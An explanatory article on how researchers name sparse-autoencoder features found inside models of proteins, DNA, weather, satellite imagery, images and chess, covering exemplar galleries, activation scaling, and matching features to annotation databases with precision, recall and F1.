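# How to name the features found inside models of images, genomes, weather and games

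## What a discovered feature is, and why it is hard to name outside text

In research on the internals of neural networks, a feature is a direction in a network's internal activity that responds to a recurring pattern in the input. The methods that find features return them as a numbered list, often thousands long, without labels, so someone has to work out what each feature stands for. This is often quick in a language model, because a person can read the texts that activate the feature. Researchers now apply the same methods to models of proteins, DNA, cells, weather, satellite images and chess, where the examples are much harder to interpret.

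A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. Each number in the list is the output of one neuron. The whole list, at one layer and for one place in the input, is a vector. One small language model has 512 numbers per word fragment, and one satellite model has 64 per ten-metre square of land. Papers call these numbers activations, but they also use that word for how strongly a feature responds. It is less confusing to call the network's own numbers its internal activity and keep "activation" for features.

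### Why single neurons mix concepts

Many neurons are hard to name because they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers usually call such neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in their own small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

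The standard explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work because features are sparse, meaning that any one input involves only a few of them, so features that share neurons rarely interfere with each other.

Superposition can't fully explain mixed neurons, though, because Bricken and colleagues found them even in networks they had trained to rule it out. They explain this with a toy network that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network gets A right and has to give equal odds to the other three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always gives equal odds to two words, and the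 loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces loss, so it favours the mixed neuron.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped to establish the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but he now rejects it. In an October 2026 essay, quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, he argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, and that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, to have one main meaning. In 2023 he had managed to interpret 1.7% of that model's neurons, but the two tests used different standards, so the jump is smaller than it looks. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines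 a single-meaning neuron too loosely, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features researchers had built to replace them.

So the case against neurons is weaker for language models than it seemed in 2023, but it still looks strong in at least one kind of satellite data. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) compared the 64 raw dimensions of AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite imagery, with existing maps of things such as water, cropland and forest. The median dimension aligned with 12 of the paper's 20 groups of concepts.

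### Rewriting the activity as a sum of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activity from a few features out of a large set. It expresses each activity vector as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₘ(x)·dₘ

Here x is the activity at one place in the input and b is a fixed offset. Each d is a feature's direction, with length 1 and in the same space as x, and the matching f(x) is that feature's activation, which is zero or positive. The full set of directions, called the dictionary, usually has many more members than the network has neurons (Bricken and colleagues found as many as 131,072 features for 512 neurons), but on any one input nearly all activations are zero.

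Two neurons and three features are enough to show how this works. Let the directions be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and let the offset be (1, 1). Suppose one input produces the activity (4, 1). Subtracting the offset leaves (3, 0), which is 3 × d₁, so feature 1 has an activation of 3 and the others are at zero. Another input produces (4, 5). Subtracting the offset leaves (3, 4), which is 5 × d₃, so only feature 3 is active. Neuron 1 has an activity of 4 in both cases, so grouping inputs by that value would mix inputs that the features distinguish.

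The vector (3, 4) is also 3 × d₁ + 4 × d₂. When there are more directions than neurons, many sums always give the same vector, and the autoencoder uses sparsity to choose one. Its first half, the encoder, gives every feature a score. If the encoder measures how far the vector points along each direction, the scores here are 3, 4 and 5. A common rule called TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, only feature 3 stays active, with an activation of 5, and the second half, the decoder, computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (4, 5). Bricken and colleagues instead used a penalty on the sum of the activations, which favours the same answer because 5 is less than 3 + 4. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the squared difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one.

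That procedure produces a set of directions that rebuild the activity well. It doesn't take meaning into account, so there is no guarantee that a person could name any of them. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

### Why text is the easy case

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard method for naming a language model's features. Researchers show a second language model some texts on which the feature has a high activation and some on which it has a low one, and ask what the high-activation texts have in common. They then have a model mark other texts for that concept, and measure how well the marks agree with the activations. This produces names such as "Postal Service or postal reform", for a feature from a dictionary trained on speeches in Congress.

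This method depends on two advantages of working with text. A person can read the examples and notice when a name is clearly wrong. The explaining model also works with text, like the model under study, so it handles the evidence well.

Mukherjee, in a blog post about the genome model Evo 2, points out that a language model cannot work out what a feature means from the nucleotides on which it fires most strongly. Even very experienced biologists need annotations to do this. Satellite data have a similar problem. Benson and colleagues write that the meaning of a pixel has to come from maps of what is on the ground. They add that geographic concepts vary on scales from single fields to whole biomes, so the scale on which a feature changes is part of what it represents, and one pixel can't show that scale.

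GraphCast, DeepMind's weather forecasting model, does its internal computation on a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe, so researchers can at least view a feature as a world map of activations that changes every six hours. But a bright patch over the Atlantic could mean a storm, warm water, early morning or just the location itself, and researchers can't tell which from the map alone.

### Concepts nobody can see and concepts nobody has

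When a feature has no name, there are two quite different things that might have gone wrong, and people often run them together.

Sometimes the concept exists but the observer can't see it in the raw data. Genes in animals and plants consist of exons, which the cell keeps in the final messenger RNA, and introns, which it cuts out. Mukherjee lists the boundary between them as something a DNA model ought to learn, since the statistics of the sequence change there. Biologists know what this boundary is, but few could find one by eye in a page of A, C, G and T, because the short motifs that mark it also occur by chance all over the genome. An observer who lays an annotated gene map over the sequence can name the feature easily.

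(This happens in text too. Cammarata describes a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. It looked like an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali.)

In other cases, people have no concept that matches the feature. The usual candidates come from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Researchers have had to convey some of what they found in it by showing positions to grandmasters. Databases can't help name such a feature because they have no entry for it.

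However, people can understand a concept that they have no word for. Another of Cammarata's neurons tracks the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive alternative. English has no word for this feeling, but it can be described in one sentence. An "unknown" concept may also be a familiar one. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for finding unknown concepts, meaning concepts that the researcher could not have specified in advance. Their example is surprise, a familiar idea that might turn out to predict which headlines people click on.

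The distinction matters most when a feature matches nothing, because researchers may be tempted to call it a discovery. In one of the dictionaries that Benson and colleagues trained on AlphaEarth, 80% of the working features matched none of the 20 concept groups. A dictionary of random directions, for which they trained only the encoder, gave a similar result. To count as a match, a feature generally had to be active on at least 30% of a group's pixels, but the average feature was active on only 1.6% of all pixels, so most features could not have matched whatever they stood for.

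Features in models of physical systems are also hard to name because experts disagree about what a concept is. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) raise this problem for GraphCast in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*. Concepts in language already come with verbal descriptions, but experts define the structures in a moving fluid in different ways. Some identify them by how material travels together, others by how compactly they summarise the flow, and others by how well they predict what happens next. MacMillan and Ouellette doubt that any single definition will suit every purpose. Two careful people could therefore draw the edge of the same storm in different places, and a feature might match one outline but not the other. A feature name like "storm" is of little use unless its author says which definition of a storm it assumes.

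### What a name has to do

A feature's name is a claim about when the feature fires, so it has to fit the cases where the feature is active and exclude those where it isn't. It also has to hold for inputs that nobody looked at when choosing it, because people can find something in common among almost any twenty examples. Bricken and colleagues ask for a description that makes sense across a diverse dataset, possibly including artificial inputs made to test it. They also want the feature's effects on later layers to be consistent with the description.

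A feature's name should claim no more than the evidence shows. MacMillan and Ouellette give the example of a feature that is mostly active around hurricanes but might only respond to air spinning fast enough at middle latitudes. If so, "active where hurricanes are" would be true of it, but "the model's concept of a hurricane" would claim too much. Telling the two apart takes an intervention, in which the researcher changes the feature's activation inside the model and measures how the forecast changes.

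Precision, recall and F1 are the main measures for scoring a name against known labels. Suppose 10 points on a weather map lie inside cyclones, and a feature is active at 8 points, 6 of which are inside cyclones. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall on the concept, which is 6/8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the concept that the feature finds, which is 6/10, or 0.6. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6), or about 0.67. Plain accuracy would be useless for the GraphCast data, where about 10,000 mesh points lie outside a cyclone for every one inside. A detector that never fired would be right 99.99% of the time, with a recall of zero.

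MacMillan and Ouellette's best cyclone feature had an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. This is a strong argument for using the SAE on this model, but a weaker one for the feature's name. An F1 of 0.48 could mean that about half the activations are correct and about half the cyclone points are found, or that every activation is correct but about two thirds of the cyclone points are missed. Papers that use an F1 to support a name should also report precision and recall.

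The gap is smaller in DNA. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports that features from Evo 2 were more interpretable than the model's raw activity on 42 of 55 tests against human genome annotations, with an F1 above 0.7 on 26 of them. The satellite results show that features do not always do better. Benson and colleagues took the feature or raw dimension that most specifically matched each concept group and scored how well it separated that group from everything else, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raw dimensions averaged 0.84 and the SAE features 0.75. The features responded to fewer things, which makes them easier to name, but they were worse at detecting the concept group.

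To name a feature, researchers first collect exemplars, the inputs or parts of inputs that show what it responds to. They then compare the feature with what people have already labelled or measured, such as the protein database Swiss-Prot or records of wind and rainfall. A language model, or for pictures a model that links images and words, can then draft a description, which researchers must test on new data and by intervention. They must also sort the features that still match nothing into artefacts, gaps in the databases and possible new concepts. If any of the new concepts hold up, people will have to learn them from examples and record them without a name.

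## Collecting the examples a feature responds to

An exemplar gallery shows a set of inputs side by side and marks where one feature is active in each. Whoever names the feature often has little other evidence, so the choice of examples strongly influences the name.

### Building a gallery

The first step is to run the network and its dictionary over a large dataset and record where each feature is active and how strongly. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, did this for ESM-2, a model that treats a protein as text written in amino acids. They ran 50,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot through it and looked at 10,240 features in each of the model's six layers. The dataset should be broad, because the collected examples can't include a kind that the dataset lacks.

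A feature has a separate activation for every amino acid or image patch, so to rank proteins or images, the researcher has to turn these into one number for each. Simon and Zou take the highest activation in the protein. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, take the average over image patches. The choice can change the ranking. Suppose a feature reaches 0.9 on a single amino acid of one protein and 0.3 on 200 amino acids of another, and both proteins are 300 long. The first protein ranks higher by maximum (0.9 against 0.3), but the second ranks higher by average (0.2 against 0.003). So the maximum suits features that pick out one site, while the average favours features that respond to a lot of the input. Chiaburu and colleagues later showed people two of the features with the highest average activation in a set of bird photographs,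 which responded to branches and water. This may be chance, but averaging would favour such features because backgrounds cover a lot of a photograph.

The gallery also has to mark where in each input the feature is active. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) report in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* that a typical feature is active on about 1% of a protein's amino acids, so most of an unmarked protein is irrelevant to the feature. Marks can also separate features that otherwise look the same. Simon and Zou found three features that respond to kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. Each had an activation above 0.8 on the proteins that activated the other two most strongly, so their lists of top proteins would have looked almost the same. The marks showed that one feature is active on a helix and a strand just before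 the enzyme's catalytic loop, and that the other two are active on different spots near the loop.

For images, a coloured overlay that shades every patch by its activation seems to work better than an outline around the strongest patches. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave galleries of examples to GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, and asked it which of two new bird photographs would activate the feature more. Across 200 features, it was right 70.6% of the time with overlays and 67.0% with outlines. This gap is modest compared with the variation between tests. Overlays scored only 63.4% in another of their tests, which also covered 200 features and used the same image model and bird dataset.

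The last step is to lay the examples out in a form that experts already read. This is a board diagram for chess, a world map for GraphCast, and the sequence underneath an annotated gene map for DNA. Proteins need two views because a protein is a chain that folds, so amino acids far apart on the chain can end up touching. Simon and Zou print the sequence with taller letters for higher activations, and also colour the three-dimensional structure. To tell which view suits a feature, they find the position where it activates most in each protein, then compare the average activation within two positions along the chain with the average within 6 ångströms (0.6 nanometres) in space. A feature concentrated only in space looks like scattered noise on the sequence but one compact patch on the structure.

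Researchers can also start with an input that interests them and find the features it activates. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a user highlights some patches of a picture, such as the markings on a bird's wing. The program adds up each feature's activations over those patches, keeps the features with the highest totals, and retrieves other images that activate them.

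### Removing near-duplicates

Large datasets contain many near-duplicates. If the top twenty proteins for a feature are haemoglobins from twenty mammals, they amount to little more than one example. They agree at almost every position, so nobody can tell from them which of the shared positions the feature depends on.

Setlur and colleagues dealt with this before computing any activations. They clustered all the Swiss-Prot sequences, putting proteins together if at least 30% of their aligned amino acids were identical and the alignment covered at least 80% of both chains. Then they drew at most one protein per cluster, so that no large family could dominate the resulting set of 50,000. The coverage rule matters as much as the 30% threshold because it keeps two proteins that share only one short site in separate clusters. Such pairs are the most useful examples, because the site is the only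 thing they have in common.

If a feature responds to a single protein family and the whole family falls into one cluster, the gallery shrinks to one protein, and the feature may look too rare to study. The family members that the clustering removed are worth checking before giving up on the feature.

The 30% threshold is specific to proteins, but other fields have the same problem. The twenty strongest examples of a GraphCast feature could all come from one storm, and those of a chess feature could be consecutive positions from one game. Taking one example per storm or per game avoids this repetition, just as taking one protein per cluster does.

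### Scaling activations

Raw activations are hard to compare across features because one feature may peak at 8 and another at 50. Simon and Zou divide each feature's activations by the highest value it reached in their 50,000 proteins, so the scaled activations range from 0 to 1 for every feature.

Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, the documentation for a set of dictionaries trained on the protein model ESMC, adds a factor for rarity:

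scaled activation = (activation / maximum) × log(N / f)

N is the number of proteins in the database and f is the number in which the feature is active at all. The second factor comes from text search, where it gives a rare word more weight than a common word like "the".

Suppose the database has 200 million proteins, and two features are active on the same amino acid:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
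|---|---|---|
| Activation here | 7 | 6 |
| Highest activation anywhere | 14 | 8 |
| Activation / maximum | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Proteins in which it is active | 5 million | 50 million |
| log(N / f) | ln 40 ≈ 3.69 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Scaled activation | 1.84 | 1.04 |

Feature A has the higher raw activation. Dividing each activation by that feature's maximum ranks B first, because B is closer to its own peak. Applying the rarity factor then ranks A first again, because B is active in a quarter of all proteins, so its presence here is less informative to a biologist.

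Neither factor changes the order of examples within one feature's gallery, because both are constant for that feature. They help when someone starts from a protein and wants to know which of its active features are worth examining. In the ESMC dictionary that Biohub studied most, 64 features are active at every position.

Under this formula, a feature that is active in every protein scores log(1), or zero, however strong it is, so it is easily missed. Because f counts any activation above zero, a feature that is strong in a few proteins and barely active in millions also scores low. The maximum also depends on the dataset. One unusual protein can set it, and adding proteins can only raise it, so an activation of 0.9 on Simon and Zou's scale might be 0.6 on a scale computed from more proteins.

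### Top examples or the whole range

The simplest gallery shows only the inputs with the highest activations. A gallery of the top 20 proteins out of 50,000 covers 0.04% of the data, all from one extreme, so it doesn't show where the feature stops responding.

Simon and Zou sample the whole range instead. They divide the 0-to-1 activation scale into tenths and group proteins by their peak activation. They take two proteins from each of the nine lower tenths, ten from the top tenth, and ten at random from those with no activation, for a total of 38. They hold back a second set of the same make-up for testing. Some features rarely get near their maximum, so if fewer than 20 proteins reach the top tenth, Simon and Zou add proteins from the tenth below until they have 24 from both tenths combined, which they split evenly between the two sets. They drop a feature if fewer than 20 proteins reach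 the top three tenths.

The ten proteins that activate the feature most strongly are included to show the pattern, and the others to show its limits. Simon and Zou found three features that all respond to TonB-dependent receptors, a family of barrel-shaped membrane proteins, but two of them also respond to other kinds of barrel. Someone who saw only the receptors would give all three features the same name.

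This scheme has two weaknesses. First, the gallery doesn't show how common each level of activation is. If 4,000 proteins peak in the lowest tenth and 40 in the highest, it still holds two of the 4,000 and ten of the 40, so it is unsuitable for estimating precision or recall. Second, proteins picked at random from those with no activation are mostly easy to rule out. A kinase feature is inactive on haemoglobin, but almost any guess about the feature would have predicted that. Near misses, inputs that closely resemble the top examples but don't activate the feature, are more informative.

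### How well people predict from galleries

A good gallery should let someone predict the feature's activation on an input they haven't seen. Most evidence on whether people can do this predates 2025 and concerns single units of image networks, meaning neurons or groups of neurons that detect one pattern across the whole image.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people nine photographs that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then asked which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, activated the unit more. Guessing would give 50%. The ten participants in the first experiment were right 92% of the time with these reference photographs, 82% with synthetic pictures optimised by a program to activate the unit, and close to 50% with no references.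 A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images. Accuracy was 73% with one strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine from each extreme. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, scaled this up to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowdworkers. Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for every network. For two of the networks, they then kept the same galleries but took the new images from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With synthetic reference images, accuracy was already near chance at the 99th percentile. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, without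 a separate cluster of moderate values, so the harder images probably weren't showing a second, unrelated behaviour, and people had learned little beyond what the extremes looked like.

People in these experiments may not have needed a concept to choose the new image that matched the reference set. The 2023 paper *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* automates the experiments with a program that picks whichever new image is closest to the reference set, and this approximates human answers well.

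There is much less evidence from people for sparse autoencoder features. Chiaburu and colleagues recruited 21 people and kept the answers of 16. They tested only two features, one for branches and one for water, partly because the task took 25 minutes on average. For each feature, participants saw five top images with a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each of 16 patches. They described what the feature responded to, then filled in the patch scores for ten new images, half of them strongly activating and half random.

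Most participants correctly identified branches and water, but their predicted scores had an average correlation with the real ones of only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 would be perfect. Naming a feature was evidently easier than predicting how strongly it would respond to each patch. A Gemma language model, working from written captions of the patches, reached correlations of 0.66 and 0.88. Six of the 20 new images had no activation, and only seven of the 16 people marked all or nearly all of these correctly. Those seven had also written more detailed descriptions than the others.

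Gu and colleagues tested far more features, but with GPT-5.6-Terra as the viewer. For each combination of image model and dataset they took 1,000 features, leaving out those that were active very often or had more than 20% of their activation on backgrounds, and chose five pairs of new images for each. The two images in a pair were very similar overall but differed greatly in the feature's activation, so a general resemblance to the gallery wouldn't give the answer away. These are the results for features of the image model DINOv3, as percentages of correct choices:

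| What the viewer saw | NABirds (birds) | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence written from the top examples | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top examples | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top and low-activation examples | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |

A second image model, SigLIP 2, produced the same ranking on all four datasets. Adding low-activation examples improved results by about six points on birds and cars, where the differences between images are subtle, and by two points on ImageNet. These results are the best current evidence against galleries that contain only top examples, but they come from a model's judgements, and nobody has run a test of this size on people.

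### How galleries mislead

The top examples can share something that has nothing to do with the feature. Gu and colleagues describe a feature whose top examples suggested pale tail feathers, but the photographs also fit a tail held in a certain pose, a prominent tail, or a bird in flight. Low-activation examples didn't settle which description was right. When they increased the feature inside the model and converted the result back into an image, the tail turned a brighter white. Adding such altered images to galleries of top and low examples raised accuracy in seven of eight tests, by at most 1.8 points.

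Weak activations may also follow a different pattern from strong ones. One reason to expect this is that people in Zimmermann and colleagues' harder tests lost much of their accuracy only slightly below the strongest activations. A name based only on top examples is safer stated with a threshold ("above 0.8, this feature marks the catalytic loop") than applied to every activation above zero.

A feature's strongest examples can change completely with the dataset. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP, an image model trained with captions, that responds to pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They looked for an equivalent in DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, and found a feature that was active on their Brazilian pictures. But its strongest examples in ImageNet were lamps. Anyone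 who had seen only the Brazilian pictures would have named it "Brazil". Searching from chosen inputs carries this risk because it finds features that are active on those inputs, whatever else activates them. "Lamp" isn't a safe name either, because it doesn't explain the Brazilian pictures.

Viewers also bring expectations to the examples. One of Chiaburu and colleagues' participants suggested that the branches feature might relate to the bird's habitat or its size. Every photograph in the set was of a bird, so anything a feature responded to would appear near one. A simple precaution is to mix in a few galleries of random inputs and see whether the viewer names them just as confidently. Chiaburu and colleagues ran a related check on their language model by shuffling the captions among the patches. Its average correlation fell from 0.35 to about zero, so its scores had depended on the captions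 matching the patches.

### When the gallery can be the label

Sometimes the best label for a feature is its gallery of examples. Gu and colleagues gave their viewer either a set of images or a one-sentence description written from the same images. With top examples only, the two scored nearly the same, at 63.4% for images and 62.9% for text. When the set also included low examples and altered images, the images scored 72.9% and the sentence 67.1%, so the sentence left out more of this richer evidence.

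People can also use a gallery of examples when nobody can describe what the examples have in common. Borowski and colleagues write that they were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image" and couldn't say how they had done it. Researchers relied on the same ability when they showed AlphaZero's chess positions to grandmasters.

A gallery is a reasonable label if people who know the field can use it to predict new activations, including moderate ones and near misses, and if no description anyone has tried does as well. It should come with the name of the dataset and the sampling rule, because the DINOv2 feature looks like "Brazil" in one gallery and "lamp" in another. A gallery also includes anything its examples have in common by accident. If they all show white tails in flight, viewers have to decide whether the feature is about the colour or the flying, and two viewers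 may decide differently without finding out. People also can't search for a gallery by typing a word, and they can't look through thousands of pictures to count how many features in a dictionary concern metal binding. Searching and counting require words, or a match to something that people have already labelled.

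## Matching features to annotation databases

Swiss-Prot's curators have marked domains, binding sites and other known parts on more than half a million proteins. If a feature is active where they marked a zinc finger and almost nowhere else, "zinc finger" is a reasonable first name for it. A program can run this comparison for every feature in a dictionary, which is much faster than inspecting galleries. It can search for the concept that best fits a given feature, or start from a concept and find the features that match it. Either way, the scoring rules have a large effect on how many features get names.

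### From a protein feature to a Swiss-Prot concept

Simon and Zou compared the features in their ESM-2 dictionaries with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, which range from single binding sites to whole domains (parts of a protein that fold as a unit). Swiss-Prot records a domain as a name and a range of positions. They converted these records into a yes-or-no label for each amino acid and kept track of which amino acids belonged to the same domain. They split their 50,000 proteins into two halves, the first for finding matches and the second for checking them. To avoid scores based on a few cases, they kept only concepts with more than 10 domains or more than 1,500 amino acids in the first half.

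Activations on their scale run from 0 to 1, so comparing them with a yes or no requires a cut-off. They tried 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and for each pair of feature and concept they kept the cut-off with the highest F1. Here are invented numbers for one feature and a concept with 20 domains:

| Cut-off | Active amino acids | Number inside a domain | Precision | Domains with an activation | Recall | F1 |
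|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | 150 | 75 | 0.50 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

A higher cut-off removes weak activations outside the domains, which raises precision, but from 0.5 upwards the feature also starts to miss whole domains. F1 is highest at 0.5, and the name is accurate only near that cut-off. If applied to every activation above zero, the name would be wrong three times out of four.

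The recall column counts domains, which is unusual. The normal definition would count amino acids, and Simon and Zou abandoned it because of features like number 7653. This feature is active on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. In the test half it was active in all 45 of them and nowhere else, so its precision was 1. But the domain is hundreds of amino acids long, and two positions gave a recall of only 0.011. The F1 was therefore 2 × 1 × 0.011 / 1.011, or about 0.02, which would put a perfectly reliable detector among the failures. They left precision as it was, but replaced the usual recall with a count of domains:

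recall = domains with at least one active amino acid inside / all domains

Feature 7653 now has a recall of 45/45, and its F1 rises from 0.02 to 1.

High recall per domain is easy to achieve, so keeping bad matches out depends almost entirely on precision. A feature that was active on a random 1% of amino acids would miss a domain 300 amino acids long only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so its recall would be about 0.95. Its precision would be tiny, though, because very few of its activations would fall inside any one concept, so it wouldn't get a label.

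The new rule also lets a feature match a domain while being active on only a small part of it. Feature 7653 matches "tyrosine recombinase domain" perfectly but is inactive on about 99% of the domain. A better name would be "two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinase domains", but someone has to look at the marked examples to find that out. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features in nested groups, might reduce this mismatch in scale, since they could in principle learn one feature for a whole domain and others for its parts. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies them to a much larger version of ESM-2.

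Simon and Zou counted a feature and a concept as a match if their F1 score was above 0.5. When recall is 1, this requires a precision of only about one third, so nearly two thirds of a matched feature's activations can lie outside the concept. Their three features for TonB-dependent receptors had F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611, and two of them also respond to other barrel-shaped proteins. If the lowest-scoring feature finds nearly every receptor, its precision is only about 0.44, and most of its activations are on something else. It got the same label as the feature that scored 0.998. "Beta barrel" would suit it better, but the matching program can only return names on its list.

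Each layer has 10,240 features, so there are about 4.4 million pairs of feature and concept, and 22 million scores across the five cut-offs. Some pairs will pass 0.5 by luck, especially for concepts with only a dozen domains, so they found all the pairs above 0.5 in the first half, scored them again on the second, and counted only those that passed both times.

The check is weaker than it looks because the proteins were sampled at random. Near-copies of the same protein can land in both halves, so the second half partly repeats the first. Setlur and colleagues took at most one protein per cluster of relatives, which would have avoided the problem. The overlap is unlikely to affect a match to kinases, which are a huge and varied family, but it might affect a match that rests on eleven domains from closely related bacteria.

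### Comparing features with neurons

In the best layer, 2,548 features passed, and the matches covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 neurons passed in any layer, and they covered 15 concepts. Simon and Zou take this as strong evidence that ESM-2 stores concepts in superposition.

The comparison of 2,548 with 46 exaggerates the difference, though. Each layer has only 320 neurons, so 46 is 14% of them, while 2,548 is 25% of the features. The scoring method also put neurons at a disadvantage. Simon and Zou rescaled each neuron's values to run from 0 to 1, then looked for concepts where the value was high, so a neuron that marks a concept by going strongly negative couldn't match. The number of concepts is better evidence, because thousands of near-copies of the same few detectors wouldn't increase it. It rose from 15 to 143, which is a real gain for naming.

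They also checked that a large dictionary doesn't produce matches by itself. They shuffled the values within each set of ESM-2's weights, trained new dictionaries on the resulting network, and repeated the comparison. No feature matched a biological concept, but hundreds matched a single type of amino acid, such as glycine. A network with shuffled weights still responds differently to different amino acids, so a dictionary can tell them apart even if the network has learned nothing. A feature named "glycine", even with an F1 of 0.99, is therefore poor evidence of what a model has learned.

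At least three quarters of the features in the dictionary have no Swiss-Prot name, whichever reported count is used. Simon and Zou report in their 2024 preprint that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of features across layers. This seems to conflict with their count of 2,548 out of 10,240, which is 25%. One explanation is that 2,548 comes from the best layer and the others were lower. Another is that their methods count matched pairs, so a feature that matched both a kinase domain and an ATP-binding site could count twice. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) cites the version published in *Nature Methods* in 2025 and gives 2,309 features, or 23% of a layer, with the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts.

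Laboratory experiments provide some evidence that the matched features track something useful. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* matches features to labels such as "kinase domain" and "ATP binding site", then examines how a mutation that changes one amino acid affects them. The more positions at which the mutation pushed a matched feature below its normal activation, the more function the protein lost in experiments. The matching did not use the experimental results, so they are independent support for the features. They are weaker support for the features' exact names, since any feature that marked important positions might behave the same way.

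### From a concept to a feature

The search can also start with a concept and look for features that match it. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues used a method they call contrastive feature search to look for features that mark protein-coding DNA and other basic concepts, in a dictionary of 32,768 features for their DNA model. They expected to find features for coding DNA because it is organized in groups of three letters, one group per amino acid, and a model can hardly predict the next nucleotide well without distinguishing coding DNA from the rest.

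The method starts with a stretch of annotated DNA, perhaps 100,000 nucleotides long. The dictionary gives a list of 32,768 activations for each nucleotide. A program averages these lists over all the coding nucleotides, averages them again over all the others, and subtracts:

difference for a feature = its mean activation inside the concept − its mean activation outside

The ten or so features with the largest differences are the candidates. The researcher then scores each one by F1, as with proteins.

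These invented figures, for a stretch of DNA that is half coding, show why each step is there:

| Feature | Where it is active | Mean inside | Mean outside | Difference | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everywhere in bacterial DNA, at about 5 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| B | 95% of coding and 5% of other positions, at 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| C | 10% of coding and 5% of other positions, at 40 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.17 |
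| D | The first 3 of every 1,000 coding positions, at 8 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.006 |

Feature A has the highest average activation inside coding DNA, but only because the sample came from a bacterium. Subtracting each feature's average activation outside coding DNA removes A from first place. Feature C then ranks first, because it activates so strongly that its slight preference for coding DNA outweighs feature B's near-perfect agreement with coding DNA. The F1 score corrects this and ranks B first.

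Feature D, which marks the start of each gene, scores badly on every measure, though it has no false positives. This is the tyrosine recombinase problem again, and counting recall per gene would give D an F1 of 1. But the subtraction ranks D so low that it might never reach the F1 test. To find narrow features, the researcher has to search for narrow concepts, such as "start of a gene".

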